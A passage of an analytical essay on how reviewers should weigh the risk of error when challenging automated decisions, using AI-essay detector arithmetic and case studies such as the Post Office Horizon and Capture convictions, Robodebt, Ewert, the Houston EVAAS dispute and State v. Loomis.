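The two tests now give different results even if everyone agrees on a threshold of 10%. Under the proof-of-error test, the challenger must show that *q* is above the threshold, so the bottom of the range must exceed 10%. It is only 4.5%, so the finding stands. Under the unsafety test, it can be enough for the top of the range to exceed the threshold. The top is 49%, so the finding is overturned. If the student also has the draft from the earlier example, the range rises to 12% to 74%, and she wins under either test.

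Doubt alone is not always enough to overturn a finding under the unsafety test. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the finding stands because the whole range is below it.

If there are grounds for judging how likely each false-alarm rate is, a reviewer should use those weights to combine the rates into a single figure instead of working with a range. If the three rates in the table are equally likely, 494 of every 1,694 flags are wrong, so *q* is 29% and the two tests agree again. Often nobody has grounds for the weights, and reporting only the 29% would then conceal that it rests on a guess.

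The share of students who cheat is just as uncertain. With false alarms at 1%, *q* is 38% if AI wrote 2% of the essays and 10% if it wrote a tenth of them. Günther calls this dependence on a starting probability perhaps the most serious problem for accounts of his kind. In his illustration, lowering the starting probability of guilt from 13% to 12% cuts the final probability from 91% to 84%, below a 90% threshold. He overstates the effect, because he holds the overall probability of the evidence fixed while changing the starting probability. If he instead held fixed how often innocent people produce such evidence, the final probability would drop only to about 90.2%, still above the threshold.

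His solution is to derive the starting point from the presumption of innocence. If a court must be 90% sure to convict, it should start by assuming a 10% chance of guilt, regardless of crime rates. The evidence must then raise the odds of guilt from 1:9 to 9:1, so it must be more than 81 times as likely if the person is guilty as if they are innocent. The imaginary detector with 1% false alarms flags AI essays 80 times as often as honest ones, so a flag alone would fall just short. This approach is attractive because the decision about a student would no longer depend on how many of her classmates cheat. But the seriousness of a false conviction now counts twice, once in the threshold and again in the starting point, and the false-alarm rate remains as uncertain as before.

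### The burden on whoever holds the evidence

The range is often wide because the institution has not tested its system or has not published the results. A wide range favours the institution under the proof-of-error test. A university that never tests its detector can cite the bottom of the range, whereas finding a 4% false-alarm rate would give its students an argument against its decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision-makers often have little incentive to give people evidence that could help them challenge a decision.

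If the top of the range counts against the institution, it has a reason to measure the detector's actual false-positive rate. The university could run the detector on essays that students wrote under supervision, or on essays written before text-generating software existed. If the rate turned out to be 0.2%, *q* would be 4.5%, and the finding would stand even at a 10% threshold. A student cannot easily run such a test. Putting the burden of proof on the side that can produce the evidence favours the other side, but it also makes the missing evidence more likely to appear.

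By the same argument, the student should produce her drafts and notes, which the university does not have. If she has none, a reviewer may reasonably ask why, though plenty of honest people delete their drafts. It seems sensible to divide the burden, with the institution providing evidence about the system and the challenger providing evidence about her own life. If the company that sells the detector keeps its test results secret, that should count against the university, which could have asked for them before buying.

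Institutions can object that this is expensive and may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the demands could be significant, but argue that if an institution can't support a challenge properly, perhaps it should not have automated the decision. Their argument is weakest when nobody has the evidence. For example, nobody can find out whether a refused borrower would have repaid, so the burden of proof only determines which side loses.

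### Punishments

The case for the unsafety test is strongest when a decision imposes a punishment. Expelling an honest student may damage her whole career, while clearing one cheat does a smaller harm that is spread over many people. Günther raises the cost ratio with the penalty. In his illustration, which uses Dutch sentences, every three years in prison adds one unit, so 30 years for murder gives a ratio of 10. Shoplifting, with a maximum of four years and a fine, gives about 1.35, so a reviewer would reverse only if the chance of error were above 43%. He offers this as a proof of concept, but the scale fails for short sentences, because one year would score a third and his account requires every punishment to score more than one.

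The idea that harsher penalties need stronger proof does not depend on that scale. Ross defends it in *Criminal Proof* on grounds other than consequences, but rejects a standard that varies radically from crime to crime. A university could apply the idea by overturning an expulsion more readily than a zero on one essay.

Günther deliberately leaves deterrence out of his costs. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, makes it central, and asks how many harmful acts a rule deters and how many harmless ones it discourages, or "chills". He adds in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that the same design question arises in private settings such as firing employees. On this approach, a sanction is justified when

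likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain).

"Chilled" and "Deterred" measure how strongly a slightly easier standard of proof would discourage harmless and harmful acts, respectively. "Loss" is the value of a harmless act that someone gives up, and "Gain" is the net benefit of preventing a harmful one. For essays, harmless acts might include using a spelling checker or writing in an unusually polished style.

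Kaplow leaves the share of people who break the rule out of this formula, and the essay example shows why. Suppose the detector deters most cheats, and AI now writes only 1% of essays. With false alarms at 1%, the detector flags 99 honest essays and 80 written by AI. Most flags are now wrong because the policy has worked. A reviewer who cleared everyone whose finding was probably wrong would clear every flagged student, and cheating would presumably return. Still, it is hard to tell a student that she must accept a punishment she probably does not deserve because it keeps others honest. A review body meant to do justice to individuals therefore has good reason to consider *q*.

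### Benefits, children and online posts

A decision to refuse a benefit is mostly about the future. Kaplow puts licences and drug approvals in this group, and says that the reviewer must multiply the probabilities by the size of the consequences, which a simple more-likely-than-not standard leaves out. A person wrongly refused a benefit may be unable to pay her rent. If the agency wrongly pays someone, it loses money and may recover some of it. If the first harm is four times the second, the threshold is 20%, which favours the unsafety test. The agency can reduce the loss from a mistaken reversal by paying provisionally while it checks. If the budget is fixed, an award to one person may take support away from the next person on the waiting list, so *R* must include that person's loss.

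In child protection, both mistakes can do terrible harm, often to the same child. Suppose an agency relies on a risk score to take a child into care, and the parents challenge the decision. Upholding a wrong decision keeps the child from a safe home, while reversing a right one sends the child back into danger. If the reviewer considers the danger four times as bad as the separation, the threshold for reversal is 80%, so the child stays in care even if the decision is 70% likely to be wrong. Kaplow makes a similar point about nuclear power stations, where even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a licence. But parents have a much stronger claim than a power company not to lose on evidence that is probably mistaken. In *Standards of proof for future crimes and decision theory*, a study of preventive sanctions, Jellema (2026) also finds that such calculations raise difficult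 questions.

The formula allows only two options, but a family reviewer usually has more. She could send the child home under close supervision, or order a new assessment within days. Each may do less harm than either of the original options. For the final decision, though, a proof-of-error test or a fresh decision is easier to defend than a rule that sends the child home on doubt about the score alone.

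For an online post, the right test depends on what the post contains. If a platform's software removes a post as spam, restoring it does little harm even if the software was right. If the software removes a picture as an intimate image shared without consent, a mistaken reversal harms the person in the picture, who will probably have no part in the appeal. Copies may spread before anyone can remove it again. A platform could sensibly use the unsafety test for suspected spam and demand proof of error for suspected abuse, but one standard for all removals would be hard to justify.

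Posts also show that the formula gives no weight to the first decision. Suppose restoring a harmful picture is four times as bad as suppressing a harmless one. If the platform removed the picture and the user appeals, the reviewer should restore it only if it is more than 80% likely to be harmless. If the platform left it up and the person pictured complains, *K* and *R* change places, and the reviewer should remove it if it is more than 20% likely to be harmful. The threshold is the same in both cases, because a picture that is 80% likely to be harmless is 20% likely to be harmful. The two tests, by contrast, are designed to give the first decision weight, one by making it harder to overturn and the other by making it easier.

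The formula does not help with essay grades or assessments of care needs because they have no outcome for *q* to refer to. A fresh decision or a check against the acceptable range therefore suits them better.

### What reviews cost and what they achieve

Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that people who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was a mistake. If those with good reason to complain are the ones who appeal, a second body can correct many errors by reviewing a small share of cases. This may be cheaper than making every first decision more accurate.

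In the essay example, suppose that all 95 honest students appeal but only a quarter of the 400 cheats do. The appeals panel then sees 195 cases, and 49% of the findings it reviews are wrong, compared with 19% of all the flags. The decision to appeal is therefore evidence that a finding is wrong, but it stops being evidence if every cheat appeals too. The easier it is to win, the more cheats will try, which is a real drawback of the unsafety test. An appeal is also weaker evidence of a mistake for loans, because a refused applicant may have no idea what is in her file and cannot be sure that she would have repaid.

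Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, adds a cheaper preliminary look, after which the court decides whether to hear the full appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, the preliminary look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The look shows whether the chance of reversal is 90% or 10%. An appellant who starts with a 15% chance should use neither, because the full appeal would be worth only $37,500 on average and the look about $7,800. The look would show a 90% chance only 6.25% of the time, and that result is worth $125,000 (90% of $250,000, less the cost of the appeal). At a starting chance of 25%, the look is worth about $23,400, slightly more than it costs. Above roughly 69%, on the same figures, going straight to the full appeal is better.

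Rerunning a lender's software with corrected data costs little, so even a small chance of error can justify doing it. Kaplow makes a related point about the early stages of a case, where the cost of going further varies greatly and a single witness or a few documents may be enough. A complaint that one bank statement could settle deserves a review on weaker grounds than one that would require an audit of the whole model.

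Shavell's calculation counts every reversal as a benefit because it assumes that reversals tend to correct errors. That assumption is much less secure when nobody can check the answer. In the terms used here, a reversal is worth *qK* − (1 − *q*)*R*, which is negative if the reviewer overturns decisions that were probably right and not very harmful. A review body that changes many decisions may therefore be doing no good.

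Reviews can also affect how carefully an institution makes its first decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal improves those decisions, at little cost if adjudicators can see which decisions would provoke an appeal and avoid making them. Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2018), in *Does the Appeals Process Reduce the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, model a decision-maker who cares more about legal errors than about her reputation, and find that under certain conditions she may make less effort because an appeal is available. A university could likewise neglect to test its detector because it expects the appeals panel to catch the mistakes. The panel can only catch them for students who appeal, and some honest students will be too frightened or tired to do so.

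### Disagreement about the costs

The obvious objection is that nobody can agree on *K* and *R*. A ruined career and a devalued degree have no common unit, and even for criminal trials the proposed ratios vary enormously. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, note that Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio is lower than Benjamin Franklin's and some "wildly inflated numbers" in the literature.

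A review body that never discusses how to weigh the two kinds of mistake still weighs them when it picks a standard of proof. As Kaplow points out, a more-likely-than-not rule treats them as equally bad. A university that demands proof on that standard before it will clear a student is therefore treating wrongly punishing a student as no worse than wrongly clearing one, which is implausible if the penalty is expulsion.

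People also need to agree on much less than the objection implies. When 19% of flags are wrong, reversal does less harm if a false finding is more than 4.2 times as bad as a mistaken reversal. People who put that ratio at ten and people who put it at a hundred will both reverse. Their disagreement matters only when *q* is small, and then a better estimate of the false-alarm rate may be more useful than further argument about values. Another starting point is Günther's proposal to weigh the two errors using statutory penalties, since legislatures have already ranked offences by seriousness. He leaves the right scale to future research.

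Some people will reject the whole comparison because they think a wrongly accused person has a right to have the finding set aside, however much this harms others. The formula can't settle that disagreement, or determine who should choose the numbers when people do accept the comparison. Shavell notes that appellants do not bear the full costs of an appeal and may therefore appeal too often. Institutions have the opposite bias, because a lender pays for its own bad loans while most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. If the lender sets the overturn standard for complaints against itself, it will probably set it too high.

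## What did courts do when a computer record was the main evidence?

The fullest application of the unsafety test to computer output is in the British Post Office cases. For almost fifteen years the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, because its accounting software, Horizon, showed that money was missing. Horizon was unreliable. The Justice Gap's *“Stark” failures exposed as two further Horizon convictions quashed* reports more than 700 convictions based on it. In many of these cases nobody can now establish whether any money was missing, but the Court of Appeal still had to decide whether the convictions could stand.

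### How a shortfall appeared

Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, recorded the transactions at each branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. Staff then counted what was there, and if they found less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. Someone might have stolen the money or made a mistake at the counter, or Horizon's figure might have been wrong. Counting the cash again could not show which, because the expected amount still came from Horizon.

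In April 2004 Richard Hawkes, who ran the post office in the village of Tacolneston, found that he was £3,120 short. He searched the branch but couldn't find the money. Too embarrassed to tell anyone, he overstated his cash every week to make the accounts balance, while the gap grew to more than £10,000. He eventually asked the Post Office for an audit. He denied taking anything, but pleaded guilty to false accounting and repaid the whole sum with money borrowed from his brother. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited* (2022). According to the judgment, he had finished repaying his brother only that April.

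### The presumption that the computer was working

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defence produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the record is reliable.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69, partly because the requirement burdened prosecutors and did little to catch the errors that mattered. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

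A sub-postmaster could see that her figures did not add up, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence of any fault in Horizon. Duranda Clarke, a branch manager accused over a shortfall of about £46,000, asked for details of large discrepancies at other branches but apparently never received them. In the case against Grant Allen, a sub-postmaster, the Post Office served a statement in which an expert, Gareth Jenkins, said that Horizon would accurately record all the data submitted to it. Jenkins had not looked at the detailed logs for Allen's branch. The Court of Appeal noted that the Post Office's lawyers, to save money, had told him not to analyse them.

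The presumption was probably only part of the problem. Many of the people who later appealed had pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether Horizon was reliable in their cases. Some had questioned it before pleading. Pauline Stonehouse's solicitors wrote in 2008 that there were concerns about it nationwide, and the Post Office arranged for a defence accountant to view the hard drive, but she still pleaded guilty. In two other cases the Post Office accepted guilty pleas only on condition that the defendants said nothing in mitigation to cast doubt on Horizon. A stricter rule about computer evidence would not have helped much if the Post Office, as prosecutor, had still withheld what it knew.

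In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption. Reform is difficult because almost every criminal case now includes some computer records, and few trials could go ahead if an expert had to vouch for every text message. The ministry therefore suggested confining any change to evidence that software generates, which would exclude material that a device merely captures, such as messages and photographs. Horizon's shortfalls and an AI detector's score both belong in the first group because software calculates them.

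### What the court decided in Hamilton

In 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court on a civil claim by hundreds of sub-postmasters and found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects. The CCRC referred dozens of convictions for appeal. On 23 April 2021, in *Hamilton and others v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal ruled on 42 appeals and allowed 39. Six more people had already succeeded in the Crown Court, according to the CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*.

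The Court of Appeal restated the reasoning later that year in *Roger Allen and Others* (2021). The judges first found that Horizon as a whole had significant problems throughout the relevant period, which created a "material risk" that an apparent shortfall did not reflect missing cash or stock. The Post Office knew of serious doubts about Horizon's reliability, so it had a duty to investigate and to give defendants anything that might undermine its case. Instead it insisted that Horizon was robust and "effectively steamrolled" anyone who disagreed.

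The judges then asked whether each appeal was a "Horizon case", meaning that the reliability of Horizon's data was essential to the prosecution and no independent evidence showed that the branch had lost money. If the data in such a case was unreliable, the prosecution had no basis.

The appellants argued two grounds, both of them forms of abuse of process:

- They could not have had a fair trial, because the Post Office's failures had prevented them from challenging Horizon's reliability effectively.
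- The Post Office should never have prosecuted them, because doing so was an affront to the public conscience.

The first ground was enough to quash a conviction. The Post Office conceded it in all 39 successful appeals but resisted the second ground in most of them. The court accepted both, holding that the same failures could support each ground and were serious enough to make these prosecutions an affront to its conscience. The second finding mattered to the appellants because it meant that the decision to prosecute was at fault, and not only how the trials had gone.

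The other three appeals failed because the court held that the reliability of Horizon was not essential to those prosecutions and that the convictions were safe. If a sub-postmaster had admitted spending the branch's cash on his own shop, for example, a court would have evidence of a loss that the software did not cause, and a bug in the software would not make his conviction unsafe. The court thus treated Horizon's faults as a reason to examine what else supported each conviction, rather than assuming that they undermined every prosecution of a sub-postmaster.

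### Nobody had to find the bug

None of the 39 appellants had to identify the fault that had caused their shortfall. Doing so would have been almost impossible. In a case about two women at a Liverpool branch, Jenkins told the Post Office's solicitors that nobody could examine the original version of Horizon, which had run until 2010.

The later appeals show that appellants could succeed without explaining most of the shortfall. In Clarke's case, an error over a savings deposit accounted for £5,000, but about £41,000 remained unexplained. Under a proof-of-error test, the Post Office could have argued that she had explained only a small part of the loss. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because Horizon was the only evidence that the rest was a real loss.

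Janine Powell's case was harder, because one important fact did not depend on the software. A £70,000 discrepancy had appeared in her accounts about a week before an audit, and just before she went on leave. She admitted making the £70,000 transfer, though she said she did not know why. A jury convicted her of theft in 2008. By the time of her appeal, many of the papers were missing, and the Post Office no longer knew whether there had been any independent evidence of a loss. It did not oppose her appeal, and the Court of Appeal found the conviction unsafe. Because Powell did not have to prove that the loss was imaginary, the missing records counted against the prosecutor rather than against her.

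Evidence about the system replaced proof in each individual case. Mr Justice Fraser had examined Horizon in litigation brought by hundreds of claimants, at a scale that no single defendant could have managed, and each appellant could then rely on his findings. This limits *Hamilton* as a model for other disputes, because somebody has to establish that the system is unreliable before individuals can benefit. A student who is the first to challenge her university's detector has no such findings to cite. The case also involved a criminal standard of proof and years of concealment, so it does not show that a material risk of error would be enough to overturn, say, a refusal of credit.

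### Real lies about an unreal loss

Many sub-postmasters had signed accounts that they knew to be false. One could therefore argue that their convictions for false accounting were safe whatever had caused the shortfall, even if no money was missing.

This argument is strongest in the case of Angela Sefton and Anne Nield, the two women in Liverpool. Auditors found 40 deposit slips and some cheque envelopes in a cupboard at their branch. These showed that the women had held back £34,219 in deposits, including donations to an animal charity. The women said in a letter that they had been covering unexplained shortages, first with their own credit cards and holiday money and then by delaying deposits. The Post Office's solicitors refused to disclose material about Horizon, arguing that the case depended on the paper slips, which had nothing to do with the software.

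The slips were good evidence that the women had delayed the deposits, but not proof that the original shortages were real. In *Hamilton* the Court of Appeal had said that each prosecution, whatever the charge, was based entirely on the claim that money was missing and the sub-postmaster had either stolen it or covered up the loss. The court quashed both women's convictions on both grounds, and the Post Office did not oppose this.

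The decision is easier to defend as a response to the Post Office's conduct than as a finding that nobody had been dishonest. Making a false entry to hide a theft is very different from making one out of fear, to match a faulty program's figures, and a prosecutor who concealed the program's faults prevented the court from telling which had happened. Some people will still think the decision too generous, because the charity did have to wait for its money.

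The court said that by treating Horizon's figures as beyond question, the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", leaving defendants to show that no loss had occurred. They could not do that without the material that the Post Office was withholding. Each conviction then made Horizon look more reliable, since another court had apparently accepted its figures. An institution can make the same circular argument when it cites its low rate of successful appeals as evidence that its software works.

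### Quashing convictions as a class

Further appeals followed slowly, though most were unopposed. After two more succeeded, The Justice Gap reported that at least 80 had succeeded so far and that 30 convicted sub-postmasters had died before receiving justice. In January 2024 a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, caused a public outcry. Two months later the government introduced legislation to overturn around 900 convictions, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

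The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 took effect on 24 May 2024 and quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland automatically, without an appeal. It covered alleged offences of dishonesty, such as theft, fraud or false accounting, committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 in connection with post office business where Horizon was in use at the time. The Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions or convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld.

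The Act's rule is much broader than the one in *Hamilton*. The court had considered whether Horizon was essential to the prosecution, while the Act requires only that the branch was using it. So someone whose case resembled the three failed appeals could have her conviction quashed in 2024 if she had never appealed, but the three people who had appealed and lost gained nothing from the Act.

Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people, but said that clearing the innocent justified this. Nobody knows how many guilty people it cleared. If the share matched that of failed appeals in *Hamilton*, 3 out of 42, it would be about 64 of the 900. This estimate is rough because the people who appealed first may well have had the strongest cases, which would make the true number higher, and because losing an appeal does not prove guilt.

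The formula from the previous section suggests that the exact number of wrongful convictions matters less than one might expect. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a mistaken reversal, clearing everyone does less harm than clearing no one when more than one in eleven convictions (about 82 of the 900) is wrong. It would be hard to argue after *Hamilton* that so few were wrong.

A better objection is that there was a third option. The Court of Appeal had shown that it could separate Horizon cases from the rest, and it could have continued to do so. But this would have taken years, and more sub-postmasters would have died in that time. It would also have depended on people coming forward, and many did not want to face the Post Office in court again. Where the papers had disappeared, a careful review might not have found much more than a quick one. As a later check, the government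 required people claiming compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence, and they could be prosecuted for fraud if it was false.

Critics also objected to Parliament overruling the courts, whatever the merits of these cases, because Parliament could do the same for a less deserving group with enough public sympathy. Ministers replied that the circumstances were exceptional, but that does not explain which cases count as exceptional. People convicted on the evidence of an older Post Office program soon asked for the same treatment.

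### Capture, and the problem of lost records

In June 1992, before Horizon, the Post Office introduced accounting software called Capture to replace handwritten accounts in smaller branches. In *Major milestone in Post Office scandal as first Capture conviction referred* (2025), Robinson reports that 2,500 branches used it between 1992 and 1999. The government hired the investigations firm Kroll to examine Capture, and Kroll found a reasonable likelihood that the software could create shortfalls. The 2024 Act does not cover Capture, so anyone convicted on the software's figures must go through the courts to have the conviction overturned.

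The first case to get there was that of Patricia Owen, who ran a post office near Canterbury. The Post Office alleged that she had manipulated Capture's accounts to inflate her claims for pension payments. In 1997 her solicitors commissioned a report from the computing consultancy MFC Partnership, which identified several faults that users would not necessarily notice. A jury still convicted her of theft on 12 June 1998. The CCRC's *Owen, Patricia* records that a single judge and then the full court refused her permission to appeal. She died in 2003. Her family applied to the CCRC in January 2024, and it referred her convictions in October 2025 on the ground that the prosecution was an abuse of process.

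Stephen Marston, a sub-postmaster in Bury, believed that Capture was reliable and the mistakes must be his own. He spent about £23,000 of his savings covering the losses, then pleaded guilty after hearing that this might keep him out of prison. The CCRC referred his case in March 2026. In November 2026 it announced a third Capture referral, for Narinder Aujla, who spent four months in prison over £10,000 of losses. The Post Office's helpline had advised him to roll each loss over to the following week, and the total grew each time.

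These referrals rest on general evidence about the software, much as the Horizon appeals did. The CCRC relied on the Kroll and MFC reports in the cases of Marston and Aujla, and also on a new witness statement from Aujla in his case. But the evidence is weaker than it was for Horizon. Kroll's finding is about what Capture could do, and no trial has examined Capture as the High Court examined Horizon. The court will also have to consider what the Post Office knew in the 1990s, since the Post Office's knowledge was central to the finding of abuse in *Hamilton*.

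Older cases are harder to review. Dame Vera Baird, who chairs the CCRC, said in October 2025 that some of the very old cases suffered from a "dearth of paperwork, dates or other information". The CCRC used its legal powers to require the Post Office to hand over everything it had, but it cannot obtain documents that no longer exist.

| CCRC announcement | Applications about pre-Horizon cases | Referred | Not referred | Still under review |
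|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 34 | 1 | 4 | 29 |
| March 2026 | 37 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| November 2026 | 40 | 4 | 21 | 12 |

(The last two rows leave out one application that turned out to be about Horizon and, in November, two that the applicants withdrew.) One of the four referrals, Gareth Snow's, involves a different system, the Automatic Payment Terminal. The CCRC did not give reasons for the 21 refusals in its announcement, so it is unclear how many were due to missing records. Some applicants may not have used Capture, or there may have been good independent evidence against them.

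Simon Edgecombe wanted to appeal against a conviction from a 1983 Post Office prosecution that did not involve a computer. At a hearing in May 2026, the court turned him down because he had no paper evidence, according to Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing*, a journalist's live report. Powell's records were incomplete too, but she had the findings about Horizon, and the Post Office had conceded her case. Lost records help a challenger only if there is some other reason to doubt the evidence behind the conviction.

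The Post Office is contesting the appeals of Owen, Marston and Snow, even though its chairman, Nigel Railton, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that he supported legislation to overturn Capture convictions as a class. He says that the Post Office, as the original prosecutor, must follow the rules of the judicial system. Lord Arbuthnot, who sits on the board that advises the government on Horizon compensation, told Computer Weekly that he found this explanation "unconvincing". The two positions are compatible in principle, since a person can doubt that a conviction meets the legal test for quashing it and still think Parliament should clear the whole group. But to the people appealing, it must look as if the Post Office is arguing against its own chairman.

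At the May hearing, the judges set a timetable for the papers to be ready by early October, but the presiding judge, Lord Justice Edis, thought a full hearing was unlikely before 2027. There was no sign of a ruling on Capture by early December 2026.

### Unsafe convictions and proof of innocence

A person who wins an appeal may still receive no compensation, because the general statutory scheme requires proof of innocence beyond reasonable doubt. The court quashed the Horizon appellants' convictions because nobody could be confident that any money was missing, but the same uncertainty would have prevented most of them from proving that none was. The government set up separate payment schemes for them, so they have not had to meet the general test. People convicted on evidence from less well-known software may have no such scheme.

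The Law Commission provisionally proposes lowering the standard to the balance of probabilities. Penney Lewis argues that the present rule conflicts with the basic principles of both criminal and civil law, and that it can be an "insurmountable obstacle". If a government paid everyone whose conviction was unsafe, some of the money would go to people who were guilty. That is a reason to ask whether a person was probably innocent, but it hardly justifies making them prove it as firmly as a prosecutor must prove guilt.

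The proposal would help some people much more than others. Stonehouse had asked the Post Office for training in case she was causing the discrepancies herself, and the trainer who watched her work thought she was using Horizon correctly. She had also rung the helpline about the shortages before the audit. She could make a good case that she was probably innocent. Powell, with a £70,000 transfer she could not explain and a file full of gaps, would find it much harder. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the conviction would be unsafe, but the person would still receive nothing under the lower standard.

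## Who must prove what when a public body or university relies on an algorithm?

The Horizon appeals concerned prosecutions, in which the state has to prove its case. A benefits office, prison service or university usually acts under weaker rules, and a person may have to disprove a figure that the institution never had to support. Whether she can win often depends more on what the law required the institution to show before it acted than on how good the software is.

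### Debts calculated from an average

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019 the government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments. The scheme compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the period it covered and calculated a debt from the average.

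Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office records her income for the year as A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while claiming benefits, but she owes nothing. The average is a fair guide only for people with steady earnings, and people who claim unemployment benefit often have irregular earnings.

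Officials lacked evidence of what each person had earned in each fortnight, sometimes several years earlier. They had the power to request it from employers and banks, and had used that power before the scheme began. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find it themselves, so someone whose old employer had closed could end up with a debt because she had no payslips.

From March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside several of these debts. The tribunal decided each case afresh, and neither side carried a formal burden of proof. But under the legislation a person owed money only if she had received more than her entitlement, and average earnings did not show what she had earned in any particular fortnight. Without further evidence, there was no debt to recover. Carney left the department free to calculate a debt from actual earnings if it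 could obtain them.

These rulings made little difference to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish them, so most recipients had no way of knowing that other people had won. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and a Royal Commission criticized it for this in 2023.

The scheme collapsed after Deanna Amato challenged a debt of about A$2,750 in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded, so there was no full judgment, but the court declared by consent that the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed that sum. The court did not have to find out what she had earned each fortnight. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he recorded that the government had asserted at least A$1.76 billion of such debts against about 433,000 people.

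The government could fairly say that recipients were better placed than officials to know their own earnings. That is a good reason to ask for payslips, and perhaps to draw conclusions if someone plainly has them and refuses to hand them over. But a recipient's failure to answer a letter does not make an average evidence of their fortnightly income.

### Risk tools that nobody had tested on Indigenous prisoners

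Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons when his case reached the Supreme Court of Canada. The prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to assess prisoners for psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert argued that the service should not rely on them for those prisoners.

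In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the correctional service had broken its statutory duty to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible. The service had long known of concerns that its assessment tools were culturally biased, but it did no research into them, though it could have, and kept using them. Ewert did not have to prove that any of his own scores was wrong, or that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners in general.

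He lost his constitutional claims, for which he had the burden of proof. One was that using the tools was arbitrary. He had to show on the balance of probabilities that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the government's aims, but there was no evidence that the tools worked so differently for these prisoners as to be useless. His equality claim also failed, because nothing before the trial judge showed that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

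Ewert won his statutory claim and lost his constitutional claims because of the same gap in the research. The service was in a much better position to fill that gap, since it held the prisoners' records and ran the assessments, but its failure to do so counted against it only under the statute.

Two of the nine judges would have rejected the statutory claim as well. They read the duty as covering factual records, such as a prisoner's age, criminal record and courses taken, so the service would only have to record a test score correctly, whether or not the test was sound. They also thought that a prisoner who objects to how officials make decisions should file a grievance and then, if necessary, ask a court to review the decision. The majority agreed that prisoners should normally do this, but found that the grievance process had not worked for Ewert and would not make him start again.

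He won a declaration that the service had failed in its duty. The court did not lower his security classification or order anyone to reconsider him for parole. That is a limitation for a prisoner, but going further was difficult because nobody knew which way the tools erred. The majority pointed out that an inaccurate test could also underestimate risk and endanger the public.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

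There is no independent record of how much a teacher has contributed to her pupils' progress. Houston's school district estimated this contribution with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares pupils' test-score gains with the average. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores itself.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith noted that the union's expert could not reproduce the teachers' scores even after seeing parts of the system under a confidentiality order. Without finding that any score was wrong, Smith held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and he allowed their claim of an unfair procedure to go to trial.

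Correcting mistakes was also unusually difficult. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everybody else's scores. A reviewer therefore could not remove the error and rerun only that case, as she could with a lender's software. A teacher who checked all her own data would still not know whether her score was right, because it also depended on data about her colleagues.

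Smith suggested that a court could avoid the dispute over trade secrets. If a public body makes important job decisions using secret calculations that deny people a fair procedure, the court can strike down the policy without making the company reveal its secrets. The district then has to find another way to decide whom to dismiss.

As in *Ewert*, a broader challenge failed. The teachers argued that the scores were so inaccurate that using them was irrational, but Smith rejected this because the constitutional test of rationality allows governments to use quite imprecise measures. The district settled the procedural claim before trial, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores for as long as the teachers could not verify them. The case supports treating an uncheckable score as an inadequate basis for dismissal, but it is weaker authority than a judgment after trial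 would have been.

### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The company that sold COMPAS would not disclose how the program weighted its inputs, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

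The court pointed out that Loomis could check the main inputs to the scores, which were his questionnaire answers and the public record of his offences. Those checks could have caught a conviction that belonged to somebody else, but they did not help with his complaint that the program might calculate the wrong risk from accurate answers.

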